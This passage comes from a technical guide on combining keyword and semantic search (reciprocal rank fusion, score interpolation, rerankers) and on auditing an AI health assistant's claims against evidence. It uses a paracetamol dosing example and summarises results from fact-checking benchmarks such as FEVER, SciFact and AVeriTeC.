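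Suppose an auditor searches for a batch number with k = 60, ranks counted from one and lists 100 deep. One passage contains the number. Keyword search ranks it first, but it is absent from the semantic list, so its score is

1/61 = 0.0164

Another passage is about batches in general and comes 30th on both lists. Its score is

1/90 + 1/90 = 0.0222

The vaguer passage ranks higher. Any passage ranked 61st or better on both lists outranks the exact match, because 2/121 is slightly more than 1/61. A passage ranked 62nd on both ties with it. For other values of k, the exact match ranks below any passage ranked k + 1 or better on both lists.

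Ten such passages can push the exact match out of the first ten results. If the other 99 keyword results also appear on the semantic list in the same order, 61 of them rank above the exact match, putting it 62nd. An auditor who reads only the first 50 merged results would miss the top keyword result.

The length of the lists also affects the ranking. The passage missing from the semantic list may have ranked 101st in that search. If the lists were one place longer, its score would rise by 1/161 to 0.0226, above that of the passage ranked 30th on both.

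None of this affects an auditor who reads the whole merged list, because it contains every passage from both lists. An auditor who stops early, however, can miss the exact match. An auditor with time for only 100 passages can read the first 50 from each list instead of the first 100 merged results. This guarantees that the exact match is included, but it leaves out some passages that both methods ranked moderately well.

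Cormack and colleagues included k in RRF to reduce the effect of high rankings by outlier systems, and they chose 60 in pilot experiments that merged 30 configurations of one search engine. If one of 30 rankings disagrees with the other 29, it is probably wrong. But keyword and semantic search are combined because they fail on different queries, so a passage that only one of them finds is often the kind of result the combination is meant to catch.

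They also reported that the exact value of k was not critical, and later results support a smaller one. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) found that k = 5 matched or beat k = 60 on all nine public collections they tested, though the improvements in nDCG were small, at most 0.018. A smaller k also makes an exact match harder to displace, which is more useful to an auditor. With k = 5, an exact match ranked first on one list scores 1/6 = 0.167, while a passage ranked 30th on both lists scores 2/35 = 0.057.

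Some systems also weight the lists, which can make the problem much worse. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026), which describes a search system for physics literature, gives semantic ranks a weight of 0.9 and keyword ranks 0.1 by default. Keyword search is meant as a fallback for exact terms, acronyms and names. But with 100 results in each list, every semantic result would rank above a passage that only keyword search finds. That passage scores at most 0.1/61 = 0.0016, while the last passage on the semantic list scores 0.9/160 = 0.0056.

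### Averaging the scores

Score interpolation takes a weighted average of the two methods' scores:

score(d) = α × semantic score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The weight α runs from 0 (keyword search alone) to 1 (semantic search alone). Both scores must be on a common scale before they are combined. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but BM25 has no fixed upper limit, and its scores tend to grow with the number of words in the query. If software averages the raw scores, BM25 will usually determine the order almost by itself, especially for long queries.

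Min-max normalisation is the usual remedy. It rescales each method's scores, query by query, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The table applies both versions, with α = 0.7, to three passages from the earlier search for "8 g paracetamol". The BM25 scores are those already calculated. The cosine similarities are invented, and the lowest in the whole set is assumed to be 0.30.

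| Passage | BM25 | Cosine | Raw average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An adult can take 8 g of paracetamol a day." | 14.5 | 0.75 | 4.88 | 0.93 |
| "An adult can take sixteen 500 mg tablets a day." | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| The harmless remark about food | 5.4 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.39 |

With raw scores, the harmless remark about food ranks above the dangerous sixteen-tablet answer, even though semantic search scores the dangerous answer higher and has most of the weight. Raising α to 0.9 doesn't change the order. After normalisation, both dangerous answers rank above the remark about food.

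Bruch and colleagues found the same problem on real collections. Adding raw BM25 scores severely damaged the ranking where the embedding model was strong, but often improved it where BM25 was the better method, because the raw keyword scores outweighed the embedding scores.

They also showed that the choice of normalisation matters little. Options include replacing the lowest observed score with the lowest possible one, which is 0 for BM25 and −1 for cosine similarity, or measuring how many standard deviations each score lies from the average. All of these multiply a score by a positive number and add a constant. The constant can't change the order of the passages, and changing the multiplier has the same effect as changing α. This equivalence is exact for a single query and approximate over many.

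Two details still need checking in any audit tool. Min-max normalisation gives the top keyword result a score of 1 even when the match is poor, because it compares the result only with others for the same query. A passage on only one list also needs a score from the other method. Bruch and colleagues calculated the missing score, but software that fills in a zero instead will rank such passages lower.

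Interpolation doesn't reliably protect an exact match either. With α = 0.7, a passage with the best keyword score and the lowest semantic score gets 0.3. A passage with no keyword match outranks it if its normalised semantic score is above 0.43.

### Interpolation against RRF

Bruch and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of interpolation and RRF. They merged results from BM25 and a small embedding model on nine collections, covering web search, medicine, finance and fact checking, among other subjects. Interpolation with α = 0.8 had a higher nDCG than RRF with k = 60 on all nine, by 0.015 to 0.032.

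They attribute the difference to RRF discarding the scores and keeping only the ranks. RRF treats two neighboring passages the same way whether their scores are almost identical or far apart. To test this explanation, they replaced RRF's ranks with a smoothed version that changes gradually as the scores change. This raised nDCG on all nine collections, although it should have been a slightly worse approximation of the same formula.

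RRF was also harder to tune. When the researchers gave each list its own k and chose the values on three collections, scores rose on those three but fell on five of the other six. On HotpotQA, one of the five, nDCG dropped from 0.675 to 0.621. By contrast, α reached a stable value with less than 5% of the available training queries, and values between 0.6 and 0.8 consistently improved results.

The choice between RRF and interpolation matters little to an auditor who reads far down the merged list. Bruch and colleagues also measured recall in the first 1,000 results (the first 100 for the two smallest collections), where the two methods never differed by more than 0.011 and RRF was slightly ahead on two collections. Interpolation mostly improves the order near the top, which matters when a judge sees only five passages.

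Even there, interpolation doesn't always perform better. When the researchers repeated the test with another embedding model, RRF did slightly better on two collections. Chauhan and Agarwal later found a much larger exception.

### The fusion tax

Chauhan and Agarwal wanted to know how often merging makes the results for an individual query worse, which an average can't show. They ran BM25 and five embedding models on seven public collections and took the first 100 results from each method. The models had 22 million to 596 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and came from three generations, the newest released in 2025.

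They merged the lists with three fusion functions: RRF with k = 60, interpolation with α = 0.7, and CombMNZ, which adds a passage's normalised scores and multiplies the sum by the number of lists the passage appears in.

The table gives nDCG@10 for BGE-small, one of the smaller models and the one used for the detailed analysis. The last two columns give the share of queries on which interpolation did worse or better than semantic search alone.

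| Collection | BM25 | Semantic | RRF | Interpolation | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 | 14.7% | 23.1% |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 18.3% | 33.4% |
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 | 19.1% | 21.8% |
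| SciDocs (citations) | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 | 14.0% | 72.0% |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.869 | 0.900 | 8.2% | 12.4% |

Interpolation beat semantic search on average in all seven collections. But on 13% to 48% of queries, it ranked relevant documents lower than the better of keyword and semantic search did. Chauhan and Agarwal call this loss the fusion tax. Nobody knows in advance which method will do better on a given query, so they also made a fairer comparison, with semantic search alone. In that comparison, interpolation did worse on 8% to 21% of queries.

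RRF did worse than interpolation on the five collections where semantic search was clearly stronger than BM25. Its average score on those collections was also lower than that of semantic search alone, even though RRF is the most widely recommended way to add keyword results. On TREC-COVID, where semantic search and BM25 were almost equal, RRF beat interpolation by 0.084. The difference was statistically significant, although the collection has only 50 queries.

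About half of RRF's disadvantage against interpolation came from weighting both lists equally. When Chauhan and Agarwal gave RRF the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights as interpolation, the gap shrank by 25% to 73%.

Stronger models didn't stop interpolation from doing worse than the better of the two search methods on some queries. With the newest and largest model, it still did worse on 14% to 43% of queries. Replacing BM25 with SPLADE, a learned form of keyword search, didn't solve the problem either.

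On the queries that interpolation made worse, nDCG@10 fell by 0.04 to 0.21 on average. For comparison, moving a query's only relevant passage from first place to second lowers the score by 0.37. Many of these drops come from reordering within the first ten results, which doesn't affect an auditor who reads all ten.

On every collection, average recall in the first ten results was at least as high with interpolation as with semantic search alone, and recall fell on only 1% to 7% of queries. But among the queries that interpolation made worse, between 10% and 43% also lost a relevant document from the first ten. On 77 of about 13,700 queries, every relevant document dropped out of the first ten.

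The averages probably understate the danger for audits, because the benchmarks contain few queries for which only BM25 puts a relevant document in its first ten results. Such queries made up at most 7% of any collection, but interpolation worsened the results for 87% to 95% of them, with a net loss of 0.14 to 0.37. Searches for a batch number, a file path or an unusual drug name are likely to be of this kind, and an auditor may run many of them.

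It would help to know beforehand which queries to leave unmerged. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to predict this from 17 features, such as query length and the gap between the top two results' scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.63 for interpolation when trained and tested on queries from the same collection. On a collection it had not seen, it averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.74.

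The same feature can predict opposite outcomes on different collections. A clear lead for the top semantic result suggests that merging is safe on Quora but harmful on TREC-COVID. Of the 17 features, 11 changed direction between collections like this. A system that switched individual queries to semantic search alone never beat plain interpolation on an unseen collection. A better predictor may exist, but an auditor shouldn't count on a simple rule to identify the queries that merging will harm.

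### What a reranker does

A reranker is a slower model that reorders the candidates after the first searches. The usual kind is a cross-encoder. It works as follows:

1. The first searches supply a limited set of candidates, perhaps the first 30 merged results or the whole union.
2. The software joins the query to one candidate, and the model reads the two together.
3. The model gives that pair a relevance score.
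4. The software repeats this for every candidate and sorts them by the new scores.
5. The judge receives as many passages from the top as it can read.

The second step is the important difference because a cross-encoder, unlike an embedding model, can compare the words of the query directly with those of the passage. This gives it a better chance of detecting a "not" or a wrong dose. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a variant that prompts a language model to answer whether a passage is relevant to a question, then uses the probability of the answer "True" as the score.

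Rerankers are slow because they can't do any of this work before the query arrives. On Chauhan and Agarwal's workstation, a cross-encoder scored 19 pairs a second, so 30 candidates took about 1.6 seconds. A BM25 query typically took less than 5 milliseconds. At the cross-encoder's rate, reranking 30 candidates for each of half a million claims would take nine days, and scoring the health service's 100,000 answers for a single query would take about an hour and a half.

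A reranker therefore receives only a small part of the collection, and it cannot restore anything the first searches missed. If the sixteen-tablet answer ranks 140th by both methods and each list stops at 100, the reranker never receives it. It also never receives an exact match ranked 62nd in the merged list if the software passes on only the first 30 results. Giving the reranker the union of both lists instead of a shortened merged list would include the exact match, but not the sixteen-tablet answer.

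A passage can also be lost after the first searches find it, if the reranker places it too low. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), a study of an industrial system, found that merging consistently raised recall in the first stage, but the gains often disappeared once the list was reranked and cut to a fixed length.

Rerankers can also make a ranking worse when the subject differs from their training data. *SciRet* (2026) used scientific text to test a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search queries. Precision in the first five results fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in a small test and to 0.368 in a larger one.

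Rerankers also have trouble with conditions on the kind of document. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) tested whether they follow requirements about a document's audience, format, length or source. On its measure, the best openly available reranker scored 14.5 and the language model GPT-4o scored 33.5, against 50.9 for a reranker designed for the task. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may do better. Still, an auditor who wants only an agent's closing reports should filter the records by type before searching, rather than write "in the closing report" in the query and rely on the reranker to apply that condition.

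Longer candidate lists don't always help. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested a reranker that reads many documents at once and found that the benefit of adding documents levelled off, and could reverse, after about 30 on one benchmark and 40 on another. This is probably because the combined text becomes too long for the model to handle well. A cross-encoder that scores one query-passage pair at a time avoids this problem, but a longer list still gives it more chances to rank an irrelevant passage first.

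Chauhan and Agarwal also measured how much reranking reduces the fusion tax, using one cross-encoder on the first 30 candidates from each source. On SciFact, the share of queries on which interpolation did worse than semantic search fell from 10.0% to 6.7%. Reranking repaired 27 of the 30 affected queries, but 17 others became worse. On FiQA, it repaired 75 of 95 but 81 others became worse, so the share rose slightly. On ArguAna, where the task is to find arguments against a given one, reranking the semantic results lowered their nDCG@10 from 0.595 to 0.479.

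After reranking, candidates from interpolation and from semantic search alone gave similar scores on average. The scores differed by at most 0.011 on six collections and by 0.018 on TREC-COVID. A deeper list or another reranker might give a different result. Keyword search may still be needed to find a batch number, even if it makes little difference on average across benchmark queries.

An alternative that takes less computation is to rerank only the candidates, using ColBERT-style vectors, one for each token. In *Balancing the Blend*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared merging methods on 11 collections and found that this reranking consistently outperformed RRF and used a fraction of the computation and memory needed to search the whole collection with such vectors.

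### Choosing a method for a collection

The right choice depends on how strong each method is on the auditor's own collection, and auditors can't learn that from published averages. The following procedure is based largely on the one Chauhan and Agarwal recommend, adapted for audits, where missing an item is usually worse than ordering the list badly.

Exact searches should stay out of the merge. An auditor looking for an identifier, a path or a fixed phrase should run a literal search and read every hit, so that no merging formula can push a hit down the list.

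**2. The reviewer reads the union if time allows.** This suits most hazard searches with a few dozen queries. If there is too little time for both full lists, the reviewer reads an equal number of results from the top of each.

**3. If the lists must be cut, measure both methods.** Draw a random sample of the queries the audit will actually use, and have people judge at least the first ten results from each method. Compare nDCG@10 query by query, and compare recall at the depth where the audit will cut the list. Chauhan and Agarwal suggest 200 to 400 queries. The margin of error on the average difference is about

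1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of queries. In their data s ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, so 200 queries gave a margin of 0.02 to 0.05. With only 40 queries it would be 0.05 to 0.11, too wide to separate most of the cases below.

Judging 200 queries with up to 20 passages each could take 67 hours at a minute per passage. That is reasonable before checking half a million claims, but for thirty hazard queries those hours are better spent reading the union of the two result lists.

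**4. Choose the merge from the measured difference.**

| Result on the sample | Method to use when the list must be cut |
|---|---|
| Semantic search leads by 0.04 or more | Interpolation with α between 0.6 and 0.7 |
| The two are within about 0.01 | RRF, CombMNZ, or interpolation with α near 0.5 |
| Keyword search leads clearly | Interpolation with a lower α, tuned on the sample |
| One method adds almost nothing to the other | The stronger method alone |

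The first two rows follow Chauhan and Agarwal, who chose weights on six collections and tested them on the seventh. Their guidance doesn't cover differences between 0.01 and 0.04, so the auditor can try both methods on the sample. A margin of error that includes zero doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, since the sample may be too small to show a difference.

*All-in-one Graph-based Indexing for Hybrid Search on GPUs* (2025) recommends giving the stronger method more weight, 0.9 or above, when the gap in nDCG exceeds 10%. But Chauhan and Agarwal found that a weight of 0.7 or 0.8 worked best on FiQA, ArguAna and Quora, where semantic search led by about that much or more. The lower values are also safer for an audit because they leave keyword search some influence on the result.

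There is less evidence for the third row, because BM25 never beat semantic search in Chauhan and Agarwal's main tests. It did in Bruch and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, by 0.682 to 0.520, and interpolation with α = 0.8 still scored higher, at 0.699. A few labelled queries should be enough to find a better weight.

The last row covers what Wang and colleagues call the "weakest link", a poor method that substantially lowers the accuracy of the merged list. Before dropping such a method, the auditor should look at the relevant passages that only it found. If there are several, the auditor can send the method's top results to the judge separately.

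**5. A reranker is worth using only if it improves results on this collection.** Testing it on the same sample shows whether it does, and whether it drops relevant passages that the first searches had found.

**6. Auditors should record the settings and measure again after a change.** The settings are the depth of both lists, k or α, the normalisation method and the number of passages that reached the judge. A new embedding model can change which merging method works better. On TREC-COVID, semantic search scored 0.01 higher than BM25 with BGE-small and 0.24 higher with the newest model, and the better merging method changed from RRF to interpolation.

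## Checking whether a claim is supported

To check whether a claim is supported, the auditor needs a good ranking and also has to decide what counts as one claim, what to search for, how many passages the judge should read and which verdicts the judge can give. A poor choice on any of these can produce a wrong verdict even when the collection contains the answer.

Suppose a patient asks the health assistant how much paracetamol an adult can take, and it replies: "Up to 8 g a day is fine, and you can take it with or without food. Most people find capsules easier to swallow than tablets." The auditor checks this reply against a collection of British leaflets, product summaries and NHS pages.

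### Splitting the answer and restoring context

The reply makes three claims that need separate verdicts. The dose is false, the remark about food is true, and the remark about capsules is unsupported.

*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that looks for claims in three ways. One program picks out sentences with names, dates or amounts, another looks for a subject, verb and object, and a language model lists factual claims and leaves out opinions. The auditor needs the language model for this reply because the advice about food contains no name, date or amount.

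The system also splits compound claims and records how the parts are logically related. "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" becomes separate claims about unemployment, wages and the period, and the original is true only if every part is true. An "either A or B" claim is true if either part is true.

Splitting a claim can also change its meaning. "Adults over 50 kg can take 4 g a day" has to stay whole, because without the weight condition, the advice could harm a 43 kg patient.

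There is little evidence that splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. When Gaddam and colleagues tested their system on LIAR, a set of political statements, ordinary classifiers trained on that set scored higher, and frequent abstentions lowered the score of the version that splits claims. The better reason to split them is that each verdict then applies to one specific statement.

The claim "Up to 8 g a day is fine" doesn't specify the medicine or the patient, so a search for it could return passages about other medicines or patients. The auditor takes both details from the patient's question and rewrites the claim as "An adult can safely take up to 8 g of paracetamol a day." The rewrite should add only details from the conversation. If the patient had mentioned weighing 43 kg, that would belong in the claim too.

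Whether a claim is supported can depend as much on its date and place as on its wording. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems, supplies each claim's date, speaker, source and country, as Dharamvaram and Hakak (2025) explain in *SANCTUARY*. For the health assistant, the auditor should record the answer's date and that the patient is in Britain, since Dutch leaflets usually give a lower maximum.

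### Writing queries for and against the claim

Using a false claim as the search query favors passages that repeat the claim over passages that correct it. Suppose the auditor searches for "8 g paracetamol" in web pages that include a forum post recommending 8 g a day and a health page that sets the limit at 4 g, both of average length. With the IDF values from the earlier BM25 example, the post scores 3.91 + 3.00 + 4.60 = 11.5. The health page scores only 8.5 because it doesn't contain "8". Semantic search does little to correct this, since embeddings of the two doses are nearly the same.

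Restricting the search to trusted documents removes the forum post, but a passage from a trusted document can also mislead the judge. The product summary on emc describes liver damage in adults who have taken 10 g or more, which shares "adult" and "g" with the claim, while the Accord leaflet gives its limit in tablets. If the judge receives only the overdose passage, it may mark the claim supported because 8 g is less than 10 g.

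The auditor therefore has to search for refuting evidence on purpose. Four queries would be a reasonable start:

- "An adult can safely take up to 8 g of paracetamol a day" (the claim)
- "Maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults" (a question that favours no answer)
- "Do not take more than the stated number of paracetamol tablets in 24 hours" (the likely wording of a refutation)
- "Who should take less paracetamol" (exceptions, such as low body weight)

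Only the claim query contains a dose. Adding a guessed limit to the other queries would make the search favour passages with that number, as happened when Akarsu and colleagues searched with invented answers.

Dharamvaram and Hakak use a language model to write the search queries. Before any retrieval, the model predicts whether the claim is supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence. It then generates questions and passages that fit that prediction, and the system uses them as queries. The model can't answer "not enough evidence" at this stage, because that would give the system nothing to search for.

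This gives the search more wordings to match, but is risky in an audit. If the model makes the same mistake about paracetamol as the assistant, it will write queries that look for evidence supporting that mistake. The auditor can avoid this by asking for queries that look for both supporting and contradicting evidence, whatever answer the model predicts.

### Selecting the passages

The auditor runs every query through both keyword and semantic search, merges the results and chooses a limited set of passages, often called a packet, for the judge. Packet sizes vary. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) allows at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) allows ten passages with their surrounding text, up to about 60,000 characters or 33 pages.

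Ten manufacturers' leaflets may all contain the same sentence about eight tablets and fill the packet with copies of it. Ullrich and Drchal retrieve 40 passages and choose ten by maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which penalises a passage for resembling one already chosen:

MMR(d) = λ × sim(d, claim) − (1 − λ) × highest sim(d, any chosen passage)

Here sim is cosine similarity and λ is 0.75. Suppose the packet already contains one leaflet. A second leaflet has a similarity of 0.90 to the claim and 0.98 to the first leaflet, so it scores 0.675 − 0.245 = 0.43. A passage about patients under 50 kg has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.60 to the first leaflet, so it scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and is added before the second leaflet.

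The same formula can remove the most important evidence, a leaflet that disagrees with the chosen one, because embeddings barely distinguish a 4 g limit from a 3 g limit. Dharamvaram and Hakak go further and delete passages whose cosine similarity is above 0.9. For doses, it would be safer to remove only passages whose figures also match.

Short passages suit the search, but judges often need more text around them. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of the reference evidence the team's system recovered from ten retrieved items. The score was 0.374 with single sentences, 0.413 with groups of three sentences and 0.522 with whole documents. Ten documents contain far more text than ten sentences, so these scores don't show that retrieving documents works better when the total amount of text is the same.

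Ullrich and Drchal get some of both advantages by comparing the claim with each passage alone, then also giving the judge the passages immediately before and after it. This would probably give the judge both the usual dose on the NHS page and the page's separate warning for people under 50 kg.

### Judging and recording

The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and some systems add "conflicting evidence". For the paracetamol claim, the judge has the leaflet's limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, which is 4 g. The assistant allowed 8 g, so the verdict is "refuted". The passage about liver damage at 10 g doesn't conflict with that limit, because it describes an overdose.

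The judge should read the packet as a whole, because the evidence against a claim may be split across passages. One passage might give the number of tablets and another their strength, and neither would refute the claim alone. Gaddam and colleagues have a model compare the claim with one passage at a time and then combine the results. This method is easier to inspect but can miss such split evidence.

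A record of the verdict should let another person repeat the check. Ullrich and Drchal have their model write up to ten questions about the claim, each with an answer and the number of the source that supports the answer. For the paracetamol claim, a question might be "How many 500 mg tablets can an adult take in 24 hours?", with the answer "eight" and a link to the Accord leaflet.

For an audit, the record should also contain the assistant's original sentence, the rewritten claim, the queries, the version of the collection, the search results, the whole packet and the judge's full reply. If it contained only the cited passage, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the judge had ignored another passage that contradicted it.

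### Claims that someone has already checked

An assistant may repeat the same bad advice hundreds of times. After a pharmacist has refuted the 8 g claim, the auditor can compare each new claim with those already checked and reuse the verdict when two claims match.

SemEval-2025 Task 7, a public competition, asked teams to match social media posts to existing fact-checks in 14 languages. *FactDebug at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Nikolaev, Bondarenko et al., 2025) describes a hybrid system that reached 86.0% accuracy when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 67.2% when they were in different languages.

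Even the higher figure is too low for copying medical verdicts automatically. A semantic match between "4 g a day" and "8 g a day" could copy the verdict "supported" from a claim about a safe dose to a claim about a dangerous one. A program should confirm that the medicine, dose and kind of patient are identical before it copies a verdict. The auditor should also repeat old checks when the leaflets change.

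### FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC

Most published results on claim checking come from a few labelled collections. FEVER pairs claims derived from Wikipedia with the sentences that support or refute them, and uses a third label for claims with too little evidence to decide. FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to fool fact-checking systems.

SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts and marks the sentences that support or refute each claim. It resembles a medical audit more closely than FEVER does, but the version most studies use is small, with 809 claims for training and 300 for development.

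AVeriTeC contains claims that professional fact-checkers investigated, with web evidence written as questions and answers. It adds a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Its development set averages 794 web documents per claim, so finding the right passage is much harder than in a set of leaflets.

### Keyword, semantic and hybrid search compared

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* searched for evidence sentences inside one known abstract per claim. On 166 SciFact claims, the first five results included a correct sentence for 92.8% of claims with BM25 and 93.4% with semantic search. A hybrid that gave semantic search 90% of the weight reached 94.0%, which is one more claim than semantic search alone.

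An equal weighting reached 95.2%. The study used 0.9 because it ranked correct sentences slightly higher on average, but the judge reads all five sentences, so the equal weighting would probably have worked better.

ClimateCheck 2025, another public competition, asked teams to search a much larger collection of 394,269 abstracts for those relevant to social media claims about climate change. *AlexUNLP-FMT at ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Fathallah, ElMakky and Torki, 2025) compared BM25, an embedding model trained for the task, and the union of their results, each followed by the same reranker. The table shows recall on the paper's 50 validation claims.

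| Results counted | BM25 | Semantic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 0.192 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| First 5 | 0.414 | 0.406 | 0.393 |
| First 10 | 0.628 | 0.564 | 0.647 |

The hybrid came last when only the first five results were counted, which is the number many judges receive. With only 50 claims, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The reranker made a much larger difference, raising BM25's own recall in the first ten results from 0.205 to 0.628.

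In a larger test, Sager, Kamaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Retrieval at CheckThat! 2025*, searched 7,718 papers for the one that a social media post referred to. On 1,400 development posts, mean reciprocal rank in the first five results was 0.622 for BM25 keyword search, 0.672 for semantic search and 0.694 when reciprocal rank fusion merged the two. Reranking the union of both lists raised it to 0.765.

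Sager and colleagues' figures suggest that hybrid retrieval helped a little and the reranker helped a lot, although they conclude that hybrid retrieval is essential. Their main comparison has no run that reranked semantic results alone, so it can't show how much the keyword results contributed to the final score.

In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, a system got credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and its evidence covered enough of the reference evidence. Ullrich and Drchal won with a score of 0.33, and Yoon and colleagues came second with 0.27. Both teams searched for evidence using embeddings alone. Dharamvaram and Hakak, who used BM25 followed by a semantic filter, came third with 0.25. The organisers' hybrid baseline scored 0.20.

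This comparison isn't a fair test of hybrid search, because the systems also used different language models and gave them different amounts of text. Ullrich and Drchal mainly credit the long packets. The comparison does show that a system can do well on ordinary news claims without keyword search. Results might differ in an audit full of batch numbers and drug names.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

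Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to show whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it, which competition scores don't show. They checked 293 claims, 100 each from FEVER and AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, and saved the search results, the judge's input and answer, and the system's final output. The judge was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

They first ran the claims against small stores containing only the reference evidence. The FEVER store had 46 passages, the FEVER 2.0 store had 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions and answers. The full stores, described below, contain millions of passages.

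They also compared five search controllers, which decide what to search for and when to stop. Their example is the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Supporting this claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France.

- The single pass searches once, with the claim as the query.
- The adaptive gate asks the model whether the packet is sufficient. If not, it searches for what is missing, such as the country Alder is in, for up to three rounds.
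- The question ledger writes up to three questions before searching, then follows up any that remain open.
- The dependency controller finds one answer at a time and puts it into the next query, so it must find Mira before it asks where she was born.
- The tool agent chooses its own searches and decides what to read.

In the small stores, one hybrid pass gave the judge all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. This is a weak test of hybrid search, because each search could return 40 passages from a store of about 50. Still, search failures are unlikely to explain the remaining errors.

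The single pass got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and the judge had complete evidence for 56 of those 62. The more elaborate controllers therefore had almost no missing evidence left to find, and they did not improve accuracy despite making two to nine times as many model calls. The dependency controller lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, partly because its model often failed to reply in the required format.

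The most common error, which occurred 34 times, was reporting "not enough information" for a claim that the reference labels as supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence in 33 of these cases. It abstained in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that automatic validation rules changed to "not enough information".

The judge abstained 15 times, mostly because it applied a strict standard of proof. For example, given evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film, it did not conclude that the film isn't a horror film. It also did not treat a claim as false merely because it came from a satirical website, or divide two numbers to check a percentage. An AI model proposed these categories of abstention and no person independently checked them, but the count of 15 comes directly from the saved replies.

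The arithmetic cases matter for medicines because the judge must convert eight tablets into grams before it can refute the 8 g claim. A program can do the conversion and put "8 × 500 mg = 4 g" beside the passage.

The validation rules were meant to stop verdicts that the evidence didn't justify. The first required at least one passage that the judge had marked as agreeing with its verdict. The second checked that a "supported" verdict covered the whole claim. The third allowed a finding of conflicting evidence only if the judge had found passages on both sides. The last triggered a second review to confirm who had said what when a claim contained words such as "said" or "declared".

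One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge had a passage saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and it correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer here and in four similar cases.

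The review of reported statements did the most harm, withholding ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One claim triggered it by saying that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared". Another triggered it because the rule treated the noun "states", as in parts of a country, as a verb.

Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changed from correct to wrong, five changed from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong before and after. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65, one fewer than a system would get by always answering "refuted".

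Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten judge models, and every one abstained on some claims that had a definite reference label. The number of these abstentions ranged from 17 to 82 of 215. An early version of the rules, which lacked the review of reported statements, lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven of the ten models.

An auditor still needs checks like these, because a verdict that cites no passage is hard to defend. But if a check fails, a person should review the claim, and the original verdict should stay in the record.

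### Accuracy against the full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against the full collections. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0, this was a copy of Wikipedia with 20.8 million passages, and for AVeriTeC it was 72,768 archived web documents, divided among the claims. The table shows percentage accuracy, first with the small store and then with the full one.

| Search | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full store |
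|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, single pass | 80 → 66 | 70 → 56 | 63 → 38 | about 1 |
| Semantic, single pass | 81 → 65 | 74 → 63 | 65 → 35 | about 1 |
| Hybrid, single pass | 81 → 62 | 74 → 57 | 65 → 36 | about 1 |
| Hybrid with gate | 81 → 65 | 69 → 56 | 65 → 34 | 2 to 3 |
| Hybrid with ledger | 81 → 63 | 70 → 57 | 64 → 37 | about 5 |
| Tool agent | 80 → 66 | 67 → 52 | 65 → 42 | 8 to 11 |

The accuracy of a single hybrid pass fell by 17 to 29 points. The hybrid pass was not the most accurate method on any of the three sets, but most of the differences between methods are too small to mean much. Repeating the hybrid run with the same settings changed its accuracy by two to five points.

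The search methods are easier to compare by the evidence that reached the judge. Of the 128 Wikipedia claims with evidence, the judge received all of it for 86 with keyword search, 109 with hybrid search and 111 with semantic search. Hybrid search, which combines the other two, did much better than keyword search alone but no better than semantic search alone.

On Wikipedia, the fall in accuracy came almost entirely from claims labelled "not enough information". The hybrid pass got 49 of those 65 claims right with the small stores and only 14 with the full Wikipedia store. For most of these claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, so the judge could easily abstain. Wikipedia has pages on the subject, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict after reading them.

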